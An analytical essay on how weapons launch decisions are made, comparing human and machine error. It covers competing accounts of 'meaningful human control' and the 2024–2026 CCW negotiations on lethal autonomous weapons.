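# Human Control over Weapons Launch Decisions, and How Human and Machine Error Rates Compare

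## How a launch decision is made and how it can go wrong

A launch decision is the decision to fire a weapon at a particular target or class of targets. The weapon may be a ship's gun, a surface-to-air missile, a drone or a nuclear missile. The decision may be made by a president, a lieutenant at a radar console or, within limits that people set beforehand, a computer. Machines have helped with this work since at least the Second World War, when a new gunsight on US warships automatically corrected for the target's movement. At least 89 armed forces have air-defence systems, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021). These systems generally have an automatic mode in which they can detect and fire at an incoming aircraft or missile without a further command.

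People disagree about how much of a launch decision to leave to machines. Some hold that a person must make every decision to attack. Others expect machines to make fewer mistakes than tired and frightened crews. A third view is that mistakes come from people and machines working together, so it makes little sense to ask which errs more. To judge between these views, we need to know what happens between the first radar echo and the shot, and what counts as a mistake.

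### From radar echo to shot

A missile battery guarding an airfield, for example, has a radar, a command module (the computers and consoles from which the crew runs the battery), several launchers, and interceptor missiles. *FM 3-01* (2020), the U.S. Army's field manual for air and missile defence, describes an engagement as building a picture of the airspace, classifying and identifying every track in it, working out what each track threatens, and controlling the fire of subordinate units.

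Detection is the most automated part. A computer checks whether successive radar echoes fit the path of one moving object. If they do, the system follows the object as a "track" and labels it, for example as friendly, hostile or unknown. Each new echo updates the track's position, height, speed and heading. An older Army manual, *FM 44-100-2*, says that in Patriot, a US surface-to-air missile system, one radar set detects, classifies, identifies and follows targets, and guides the missile after launch.

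Classification determines what kind of object the track is (an aircraft, a cruise missile or a ballistic missile), largely from its speed and trajectory. Identification, which is harder, determines whose it is. In an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF), the battery sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft sends back the right reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is poor evidence that it is hostile, because airliners don't carry the military codes and a friendly pilot's set may be broken or hold yesterday's code. So the computer also compares the track with the zones in which the battery may fire. Bode and Watts describe these zones as based on data about the flight paths of civil and friendly military aircraft, which someone has to supply. If several tracks look hostile, the command module ranks them by rules that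 people programmed in advance.

In manual mode, an operator checks the track against the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when the crew may fire and at what) and then authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the computer fires at any track that meets the programmed criteria, while the operator watches and can stop it. Crews can also automate one step and not another. Patriot, for example, has separate settings for identification (automatic or manual) and engagement (automatic or semi-automatic). An operator may therefore authorise a launch against a track whose "hostile" label no person has checked.

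The launcher then releases one or more interceptors. Before launch, the crew can abort by holding fire. Afterwards, they may be able to destroy or divert a missile that still takes guidance from the ground, but they cannot recall a shell. The crew often has very little time to reconsider. A missile that comes over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship arrives in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres a second. Detection, identification, the decision and the interceptor's flight all have to fit into that time.

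In automatic mode, people still make the launch decision, but earlier, when they draw the zones, write the criteria, choose the mode and switch the system on. That decision covers a class of tracks that do not yet exist.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in terms of a loop. A person is in the loop if each attack requires that person's approval. A person is on the loop if the weapon will attack unless that person stops it. People are out of the loop if they can neither approve nor stop an attack.

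Bode and Watts use a finer scale, which they take from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person deliberates about a specific target before starting an attack.
2. A person picks from a list of targets that a program suggests.
3. A program picks the target, and a person must approve.
4. A program picks the target, and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. A program picks the target and attacks with no human involvement.

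They classify human approval of a machine's choice as "on the loop", and they observe that at machine speed the need for approval can shrink in practice to a limited time to veto. In the plainer usage, a person is "in the loop" whenever the weapon formally needs their approval, however rushed it is. Neither label indicates how much control that approval provides.

The US Department of Defense policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) essentially defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This includes weapons that a human supervisor can override. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, though software may find, track and rank targets and time the shot. Under the directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group,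 but a model of aircraft does not. By these definitions, the battery at the airfield is autonomous in automatic mode and semi-autonomous in manual mode, even though the hardware and crew are the same.

Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story.

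Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) distinguishes the two by when they are used. An autonomous weapon operates when forces carry out an attack, while decision-support software is also used earlier, when staff set objectives and draw up target lists, perhaps days before anyone fires. The software may flag relevant information, forecast what the enemy will do, or recommend an action. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, the attack can follow at once, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person acts on it.

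That extra step protects people only if the human checks the machine's output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept such output without adequate checking, can turn the human into a passive approver. There is then little practical difference between the two kinds of system, although they remain formally different.

American practice already includes both arrangements. The directive exempts operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against incoming objects in an attack too fast or too heavy to handle one shot at a time. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine to anticipate systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg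 that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true, since the doctrine looks ahead and the official was describing the present, but how much human control the official's statement promises depends on which decisions count as critical.

### What counts as an error, and where errors start

Three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, apply to attacks. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

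A shot can also be wrong without breaking any of these rules, as when a battery shoots down an aircraft from its own side. The Department of Defense therefore uses a broader category, "unintended engagement," which means force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It includes civilian damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

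Launch errors have several sources, each needing a different remedy. One is a sensor fault, such as when a radar shows an object that is not there, merges two aircraft into one track, or follows an enemy decoy. A sensor that is working correctly can also miss important details. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to make out the coloured emblem on a hospital roof.

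In a wrong identification, the object is real and the track is accurate, but the label is wrong. Devitt and colleagues find that in ground strikes, attackers commonly either miss signs that civilians are present or see the civilians and mistake them for combatants. Stale data produce a similar result. The information was correct when someone entered it but is now out of date, for example because an airline has rerouted a flight or a family has moved into a former command post. Faster updates might help with this problem, but better perception by the operator would not.

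Procedure fails when the right information exists but does not reach the people making the decision. This can happen when a crew skips a step, two units each assume the other has checked, or nobody consults the no-strike list of places that forces must not attack. Devitt and colleagues find that such checks are hardest to make in self-defence and in attacks at short notice.

Unauthorised or accidental firing differs from other failures because nobody with the authority to fire has decided to do so. A live missile may launch during a drill, an electrical fault may close the firing circuit, a crew member may act without orders, or an intruder may get into the network. The remedies are locks, codes and interlocks, since skill at telling friend from enemy does not prevent these firings.

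Real cases usually involve more than one kind of failure. The Patriot air defense system shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, and CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, attributes this to a complex mix of human and machine failures.

### False and missed engagements

Whatever the source, the outcome falls into one of four cells.

| | Fire | Hold fire |
|---|---|---|
| **Real threat or lawful target** | Correct engagement | Missed engagement |
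| **Anything else** | False engagement | Correct restraint |

A false engagement means firing at something the crew should not have attacked. A missed engagement means failing to fire at a real threat or lawful target. Missed engagements get less attention, but failing to fire at an anti-ship missile can kill everyone aboard the ship.

A person or machine deciding whether to launch fires when the evidence that a track is hostile passes a threshold. Some harmless tracks look more hostile than some hostile ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Raising the threshold means the battery fires at fewer harmless tracks but lets more hostile ones through, and lowering it does the reverse. Only greater skill, which may come from a better sensor, more time or better training, can reduce both errors. The Department of Defense accepts this trade-off in its directive, where minimising failure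 means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. The mission has to be included because a weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements. A low rate of false engagements is therefore not proof of skill, since it may only reflect a high threshold. Judging skill also requires the rate of missed engagements.

There is a further difficulty, which is that real threats are usually rare. Suppose that 10,000 tracks cross the battery's sky and 10 are hostile. The base rate, the share of all tracks that are real threats, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that a classifier catches 99% of hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9.9 of the 10 hostile tracks, or nearly all of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless ones, which is about 100. Of roughly 110 alarms only 10 are right:

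9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 99.9) ≈ 9%

So about ten alarms in eleven are false, although the classifier is right about 99% of all tracks. A program that labelled every track harmless would be right about 99.9% of them but would miss every hostile one. Most of the alarms are false because hostile tracks are so rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 tracks were hostile, as they might be during a mass attack, the same classifier would flag 990 hostile and 90 harmless tracks, and 92% of its alarms would be right. A crew can therefore learn little from the classifier's record in one setting about how far to trust an alarm in another.

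Moving the threshold reduces one type of error, either missing hostile tracks or mistaking harmless ones for hostile, but increases the other. The figures below assume that the evidence scores of hostile and harmless tracks follow two bell curves of equal width, and that skill stays at the level in the example.

| Threshold | Hostile tracks caught, of 10 | Harmless tracks flagged, of 9,990 | Alarms that are right |
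|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.99 | about 590 | 1.7% |
| As in the example | 9.9 | about 100 | 9% |
| High | 8.2 | about 1 | 89% |

At the high setting the alarms are mostly trustworthy, and nearly two hostile tracks in ten get through.

How much a second check helps depends on whether the operator's mistakes are independent of the machine's. If they are, and the operator has the same error rates as the machine, checking each of the 110 alarms leaves about 9.8 hostile tracks and one harmless track, so 91% of the confirmed alarms are right. Independence is a strong assumption because the operator and the machine judge the same radar picture under the same time pressure, and automation bias makes it even less likely to hold. An operator who confirms every true alarm and nine in ten of the false ones leaves about 90 harmless tracks marked for attack and raises the share of correct alarms only from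 9% to 10%.

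## What "meaningful human control" means

People who want limits on autonomous weapons have settled on the term "meaningful human control" for the demand that people keep enough knowledge, time and authority over an attack for the decision to be theirs. An operator who confirms nearly every alarm lacks this control, because the machine in effect makes the decisions even though the operator is formally in the loop. Governments as far apart as Austria's and Russia's say that people should control these weapons, but they disagree about what a person has to control, at what moment and how closely.

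### Article 36 and its four elements

The British group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" and began using it in 2013. The group is named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In April 2016 its managing partner, Richard Moyes, explained the phrase to diplomats in a background paper, *Key elements of meaningful human control*. Moyes starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, without clearly understanding what is happening, isn't in control in any substantive sense.

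Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Moyes replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would be just as vague until states settled what people must know and be able to do. He proposed four elements as a start:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It responds in expected ways, it is not prone to failure, any failure is a safe one, and the people who use it can understand how it works.
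- The user has accurate information about the outcome the commander wants, about the weapon (which objects it will treat as targets, how far its blast reaches) and about the place where it will operate, including whether civilians are there.
- A person judges the situation and activates the weapon while that information is still fresh, and may need to be able to step in later if the weapon runs for a long time.
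- There is accountability, which covers the commander and also the wider system that produces the weapon, maintains it and supplies the information.

Control in this sense comes in degrees. When two areas are equally complex, a weapon that operates over the larger one, or for a longer time, is less predictable, so its user has less control over it. People and vehicles may enter the area after the commander last looked, or the commander's aims may change. A large but simple area, such as a stretch of sea, can still be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

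Moyes wants people to control each individual attack, and an attack in the legal sense can include several shots at several objects. A person therefore need not approve every shot, but a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human judgement, so it matters a great deal where one attack ends. Moyes worries that autonomy will stretch the idea of an attack until a single decision covers what used to be a whole operation. It is fairly natural to call it one attack, or one act of defence, if a battery's automatic mode stays on for an hour, but not if it stays on for three months. Moyes did not set a limit in hours or square kilometres, so two governments can accept his four elements and still disagree about the same battery.

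### Rival accounts

The US Department of Defense chose a different phrase before Article 36 began using its own. The department issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and reissued it in 2023. Both versions require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgement in advance, when deciding whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what, so a person does not have to approve each attack. In a working paper for the 2018 Geneva talks, the US delegation argued that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation, and that human involvement is meant to make the machine carry out the commander's intention.

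The formula is loose, but other parts of the directive are more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its displays must be clear to a trained operator. Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons outside the exempt classes before development and again before fielding. This arrangement suits defences that must fire faster than anyone can approve a shot, and under it a hurried button press doesn't count as proof of control. Its weakness is that the department itself judges which level is appropriate, so it is hard for an outsider to show that a level was too low.

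*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, bases control on whether a weapon's behaviour responds to human reasons, however many layers of software lie in between. It sets two conditions. Under "tracking", the whole system of people and devices must respond to the relevant moral reasons and facts in the circumstances. For example, a missile battery would have to hold fire if the object on its radar were an airliner. Under "tracing", the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

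A weapon can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. A battery may meet the tracking condition by distinguishing airliners from missiles very well, yet fail the tracing condition because its crew has no idea when it fails. A remotely piloted drone with a blurred camera may fail the tracking condition even though a person steers it the whole time. On this account, control therefore does not always increase when a human is added or decrease when one is removed. The account is difficult to apply. An engineer can test whether software separates airliners from missiles, but it is much less clear how to test whether the software responds to the reasons that bear on proportionality, or whose reasons should count when the commander and the designers differ.

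In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini propose something closer to a set of rules. They want a person to catch the weapon's mistakes, be accountable for the attack and act as the moral agent behind it. How much involvement this takes depends on the weapon, the target and the surroundings, so they grade it with Sharkey's five-level scale, described earlier. By default, a person deliberates about the specific target or chooses from a program's suggestions, though states may agree on exceptions. They accept a short window for a veto only for defensive weapons that fire at objects such as incoming missiles, and they never accept a weapon with no human involvement.

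A rulebook like this is easier to check than a formula about appropriate judgement, but it relies awkwardly on the machine's classification. Whether a veto is enough depends on whether the target is a missile or a crewed aircraft, and the main danger in air defence is that the computer has labelled an aircraft as a missile.

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over the military targeting process, and she thinks the debate wrongly concentrates on the moment of release. Commanders set aims, analysts propose and check targets, lawyers advise, and planners match a weapon to the target before a crew carries out the attack. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb on coordinates may see nothing of the target and rely entirely on what others have established. If control meant the operator's own awareness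 at the moment of release, this ordinary strike by a crewed aircraft would lack it.

That is a fair description of how armed forces work, but when control is spread over many people, there may be nobody who knows enough to call off the attack. Moyes anticipated something like this in 2016. He accepted that the necessary information may come from a wider system of people and machines, but said it must come together somewhere so that a person can make an informed judgement. It is usually easy to find where that happens in a pre-planned strike. When a battery is in automatic mode, the person making the judgement may be the officer who switched the mode on, if that officer knew how the software tells targets apart and what else was flying.

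### The Geneva text

Diplomats have debated these ideas for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) held 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

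The group worked from a draft that it kept revising. The draft's central phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", combines the American "judgment" with the campaigners' "control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Brazil's delegation said "context-appropriate" means that the control required varies with the nature of the system, the environment and the mission.

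The demand weakened over successive drafts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a November 2024 version would have banned the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 the ban was gone. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), human judgement and control is "needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, and states "should" ensure such judgement and control through five measures, among others. The chair had also moved the phrase from the part on existing law to the one on obligations specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move fits the United States' 2025 argument that IHL does not itself require human control. The British delegation conceded the point but maintained that human control is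 essential for complying with IHL.

The December 2025 draft has the following five measures, lettered A to E. States changed some of them before September.

**A.** States should operate lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under a responsible chain of command and control. A human must assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. Ethical considerations also deserve due regard. For the battery at the airfield, a commander is responsible for switching it on and someone must have judged whether its way of choosing targets is lawful, but nobody need have judged the particular track.

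**B.** The people responsible must be able to adequately anticipate and control the weapon's effects. The draft would ensure this by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can undertake by itself. This is close to Moyes's point about time and space, and again the draft gives no numbers.

**C.** The system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during the operation. A battery that learned during a raid to fire at slower objects than its crew had specified would presumably fail this requirement. The draft allows smaller adjustments but has no test for when a change becomes significant.

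**D.** States should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. Because of the "and/or", a drone that circles for an hour looking for targets and then destroys itself satisfies this measure, even if nobody can call it back during that hour.

States should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross explains why in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A tank or warship is military by nature and stays so, but a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then and an ordinary bus by the afternoon, when an autonomous weapon might still strike it.

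None of these measures requires a person to approve a particular attack, or even to have the chance to veto one. An army could meet all five with a weapon that nobody monitors, if people had restricted it tightly enough beforehand. The draft is therefore closer to the American directive and Ekelhof's account than to Amoroso and Tamburrini's model.

The text lost several provisions in 2026. By July the restriction to objects that are military by nature was gone, and the ICRC asked states to restore it and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, ethical considerations, or the design and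 development of the weapons. It also refers only to IHL, where earlier versions covered all international law. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Predictable, reliable and transparent technology was the first of Moyes's four elements, so the states have agreed that people must control these weapons but have deleted much of what, in his view, makes a weapon controllable. The UNODA programme lists a side event at the September session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

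The final report also characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Before the report's adoption, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that a weapon's capability determines whether it qualifies, whatever its purpose or primary function. On that reading, the battery would seem to qualify even while its crew runs it in manual mode, since it could operate without them. He also said that a particular formation chosen by the attackers is a "specific group of targets", whereas a class of targets from which the system itself chooses is not. The American directive makes the same distinction.

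Aurel Sari doubts that the wording settles much. His *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) notes that earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that only supports a weapon, such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a network where one sensor finds the target, another confirms it and whichever launcher is free fires, the components that make up the "weapon" may change from one shot to the next. This makes it hard to know beforehand which machine people are supposed to control.

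Türkiye joined the consensus but read the text narrowly. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said shortly before the adoption that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". In Türkiye's view, they do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Paragraph 36(d) of the report still permits autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Türkiye reads even the word "must" in the text as repeating only the obligations that each state already has.

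Russia holds a similar position. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting the following week that human control helps ensure compliance with IHL and that states should decide its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. Under Türkiye's reading, combined with the American view that IHL contains no separate requirement of human control, the paragraph on control requires nothing of a state that believes it already complies. Austria, which wants a treaty, complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but it still regarded the text as a solid basis for negotiations.

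### Votes, mandates and the American directive

By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, and 70 of them were voting parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. A month later the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for such negotiations, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). But states decide by consensus under the CCW, so even a large majority matters little if a military power refuses.

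The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. According to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners had asked it for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The parties instead agreed on a two-year mandate to "develop" an instrument. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the stronger word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group will draw up the instrument and recommend its legal status, and a binding protocol remains an option.

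Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions seem reasonable, because the parties have a mandate to produce an instrument for the first time, but the countries that voted against the October resolution have given up very little. Over the two years, the parties will also have to settle what the September text left open, above all whether "control" adds anything to existing law.

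American forces follow their own directive, which may also be changing. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, and that period ran out by the end of September. It is unclear whether a revised directive has appeared. The defence authorisation act for the fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees of Congress, but not the public, within 30 days of a change to the directive. A Senate committee has also drafted legislation, which if enacted would bind the Pentagon more firmly than a directive, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own directives.

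In any revision of the directive, the provisions around the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" may matter more than the phrase itself. A new directive could keep the phrase word for word and still reduce human control in practice, either by widening the exemptions from senior review or by relaxing the requirement that a weapon stop or request input when it cannot stay within the commander's intentions.

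### Ten seconds to veto

A hypothetical case shows where the accounts differ. An air-defense battery at an airfield is in automatic mode. Its computer labels a track as an incoming cruise missile and begins a ten-second countdown. The operator sees the track's symbol, speed, height and label. The battery will launch an interceptor unless she presses a key. She has time to press it and perhaps to notice that the object is climbing, but not to call civil air traffic control.

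Suppose this happens on two nights, and the operator has ten seconds on both. On the first night, the authorities have closed the airspace and expect a missile raid. The commander, who knows the software's weaknesses, has switched on automatic mode for one hour and only for tracks that move like missiles. On the second night, the battery has been in automatic mode for three months beside an open air route. Its targeting criteria cover crewed aircraft as well as missiles, and nobody has updated the flight-path data since an airline changed its routes.

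| Account | First night | Second night |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Probably under control | Not under control |
| US directive | Acceptable | Depends on what the department finds appropriate |
| Tracking and tracing | Met, if the criteria really separate missiles from aircraft | Tracking fails |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | A veto is enough | A veto is not enough |
| Ekelhof | Control lies in the preparation | The preparation was poor, and so is the control |
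| December 2025 draft | Probably met | Measure B probably fails |

The operator has the same veto on both nights, but most of the verdicts change because of the work that people did, or failed to do, before the countdown began. On the first night, the commander's decision covers a short period and a small class of objects, and it is based on fresh information. The operator's key is useful extra protection. On the second night, the key is almost the only protection an airliner has, and the operator has no way of knowing that the route data are out of date.

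With a longer countdown on the second night, say two minutes, she could call air traffic control and learn that the track is an airliner. But a cruise missile may not leave her two minutes, and she would have to suspect the label before she called (the evidence on human checks, below, addresses how often operators do). Correcting the route data would protect the airliner without requiring any extra time.

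The American formula is the hardest to apply to the second night. The battery is a supervised defence of a base, so the directive may exempt it from senior review. An official could argue that the judgement exercised three months earlier was appropriate. Another could object that the battery no longer carries out the commander's intention, since no commander intended to fire at airliners. The directive's wording supports both arguments, and the department decides between them.

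Someone who believes that a person must decide on each target would also reject the arrangement on the first night. The commander decided to let the battery fire at a class of objects before this object existed. The operator can stop the shot, but if she does nothing for ten seconds, the battery launches the interceptor without anyone having decided to fire at that object.

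## The case that a person must decide

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and the Stop Killer Robots campaign all want people to decide whom and what a weapon attacks. Many of their arguments come from philosophers such as Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. Some concern error rates and assume that a person will grasp a situation that sensors misread, doubt a false alarm and slow a crisis down. These arguments would fail if machines turned out to make fewer mistakes. Others would apply even to a machine that never erred. Proponents argue that a machine can't be held responsible for a killing, and that killing someone because a sensor reading matched a profile denies that person's dignity.

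The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) makes the same distinction and observes that opponents increasingly rely on objections that don't depend on technology. Its examples suggest why, since it is easy to doubt that a machine could pick out individual fighters in a crowded city but much harder to doubt that one could defend a warship against strike aircraft.

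### Context and doubt

Whether someone is a lawful target often depends on facts that no sensor measures. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection from attack if he steals them for his own gain, but if he does it to help the enemy, he loses that protection for as long as he takes part in the hostilities. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium read it as surrender while the United States and Canada read it as a wish to negotiate.

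*Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that people can often resolve such ambiguities because they can identify with other people and so pick up tone of voice and body language. It adds that people have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular case, and that their empathy can restrain them from killing.

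Proportionality requires a different kind of judgement. Asaro argues that a program could not look up the values of civilian lives and military objectives, because the moral judgement itself partly determines them. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, Cottier's (2023) report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, likewise concludes that people must endorse these judgements, which are more about values than numbers.

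The law presumes that a person is a civilian when their status is in doubt, so whoever decides whether to fire has to recognize that doubt. A program can report low confidence, but only about the kinds of evidence its designers gave it. A person can also ask whether an alarm makes sense at all, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a computer warned of an American nuclear attack. Such hesitation may also slow escalation, one of the dangers the ICRC associates with autonomous weapons. If two armies' automatic systems react to each other, they could exchange fire several times before anyone asks whether the first shot was a mistake.

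The argument assumes that lawful and unlawful targets often differ in ways that only context reveals, and that people understand context better than machines do. It also assumes that the person at the controls has the time and information to use that understanding. A soldier at a checkpoint may have both, but an operator who has ten seconds to decide and sees a symbol on a screen rather than anyone's body language rarely does.

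In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. He challenges a hypothetical case from Human Rights Watch, in which a frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch expects the soldier to recognise her fear and the children's game, whereas a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. In Heller's version, the soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a friend killed, there is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. Heller thinks this soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

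Heller also argues that the law requires less judgement of intent than critics suppose. A soldier in enemy uniform is a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and he gains protection by surrendering in a recognised way, such as raising his hands. Machines are well suited to recognising uniforms and raised hands. Heller concedes that a person would do better if the toy guns looked real and the mother's words didn't settle the matter. He also accepts that machines will struggle to assess military advantage, though he sees no reason to think soldiers do it well.

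He makes a good case that exhausted soldiers misjudge people, but he has much less evidence that machines would judge them better. One of his figures comes from a Chinese company's software that sorts photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy. Another comes from a security product that recognises some types of gun with nearly 95% certainty. Neither task involves smoke, damaged equipment or an enemy trying to deceive the software. Where real threats are rare, as in the earlier battery example, even a very accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms.

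Heller also relies heavily on precision, which is different from identification. He argues that a tiny drone that kills only the person it is aimed at causes no incidental civilian harm, but such a drone could still be aimed at someone it has misidentified. His list of recognised acts of surrender comes from a 1987 ICRC commentary, while the ICRC now stresses that states have agreed on no single method. A machine programmed to recognise only the listed gestures might fire at someone whose surrender a human soldier would have understood.

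The perceptive soldier and the exhausted one are both imagined, but real armies have both kinds. No one can judge the argument from context without measuring how often each kind of mistake happens.

### Who answers for a killing

If a soldier deliberately shoots a prisoner, a prosecutor can charge him. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that nobody could be prosecuted in his place if a fully autonomous weapon did the same thing. The machine lacks the intent that criminal law requires, and punishing it would be pointless because it can't suffer or be deterred. The commander didn't choose the victim, so he isn't directly liable. Commanders can also be liable under international criminal law for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but the two groups argue that in most cases a commander could neither prevent nor punish the acts of a robot that operates independently.

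The argument assumes that someone should be able to answer for every unlawful killing, that a machine can't, and that the people who built and launched it are too far removed to answer instead. If so, greater accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because even a machine that killed unlawfully once in a million attacks would leave one death that nobody could answer for.

The best reply is that the people who launch a weapon are not so far removed. A guest post on an ICRC blog, which doesn't represent the organisation's policy, argues that the software only carries out a process that people defined, so people still make the decision, but earlier, as with the battery in automatic mode. Cottier similarly argues that a person who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon is the criminal and the weapon is the tool. For malfunctions, he would hold the designers, manufacturers, programmers and users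 responsible, and ultimately the state, which has a duty to test its weapons beforehand.

This reply works well for recklessness, because an officer who switches on a weapon without knowing what it might strike is at fault from that moment. It works less well for honest mistakes. If the officer tested the weapon, restricted it sensibly and followed the rules, and it still killed a family, there may be no crime for anyone to answer for. But the same is true when a guided bomb goes astray or a careful pilot misidentifies a house, and Heller concludes that soldiers and autonomous weapons don't differ significantly in terms of criminal responsibility.

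Still, a pilot can explain to an investigator why that house looked like a command post. With an autonomous weapon, the officer can explain only why he switched it on, a programmer can explain the target profile, and a third person can explain why the map was out of date. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) lists this "diffusion of moral responsibility" among its central ethical concerns. Large organisations already spread responsibility this way without autonomous weapons, so they make an existing problem worse.

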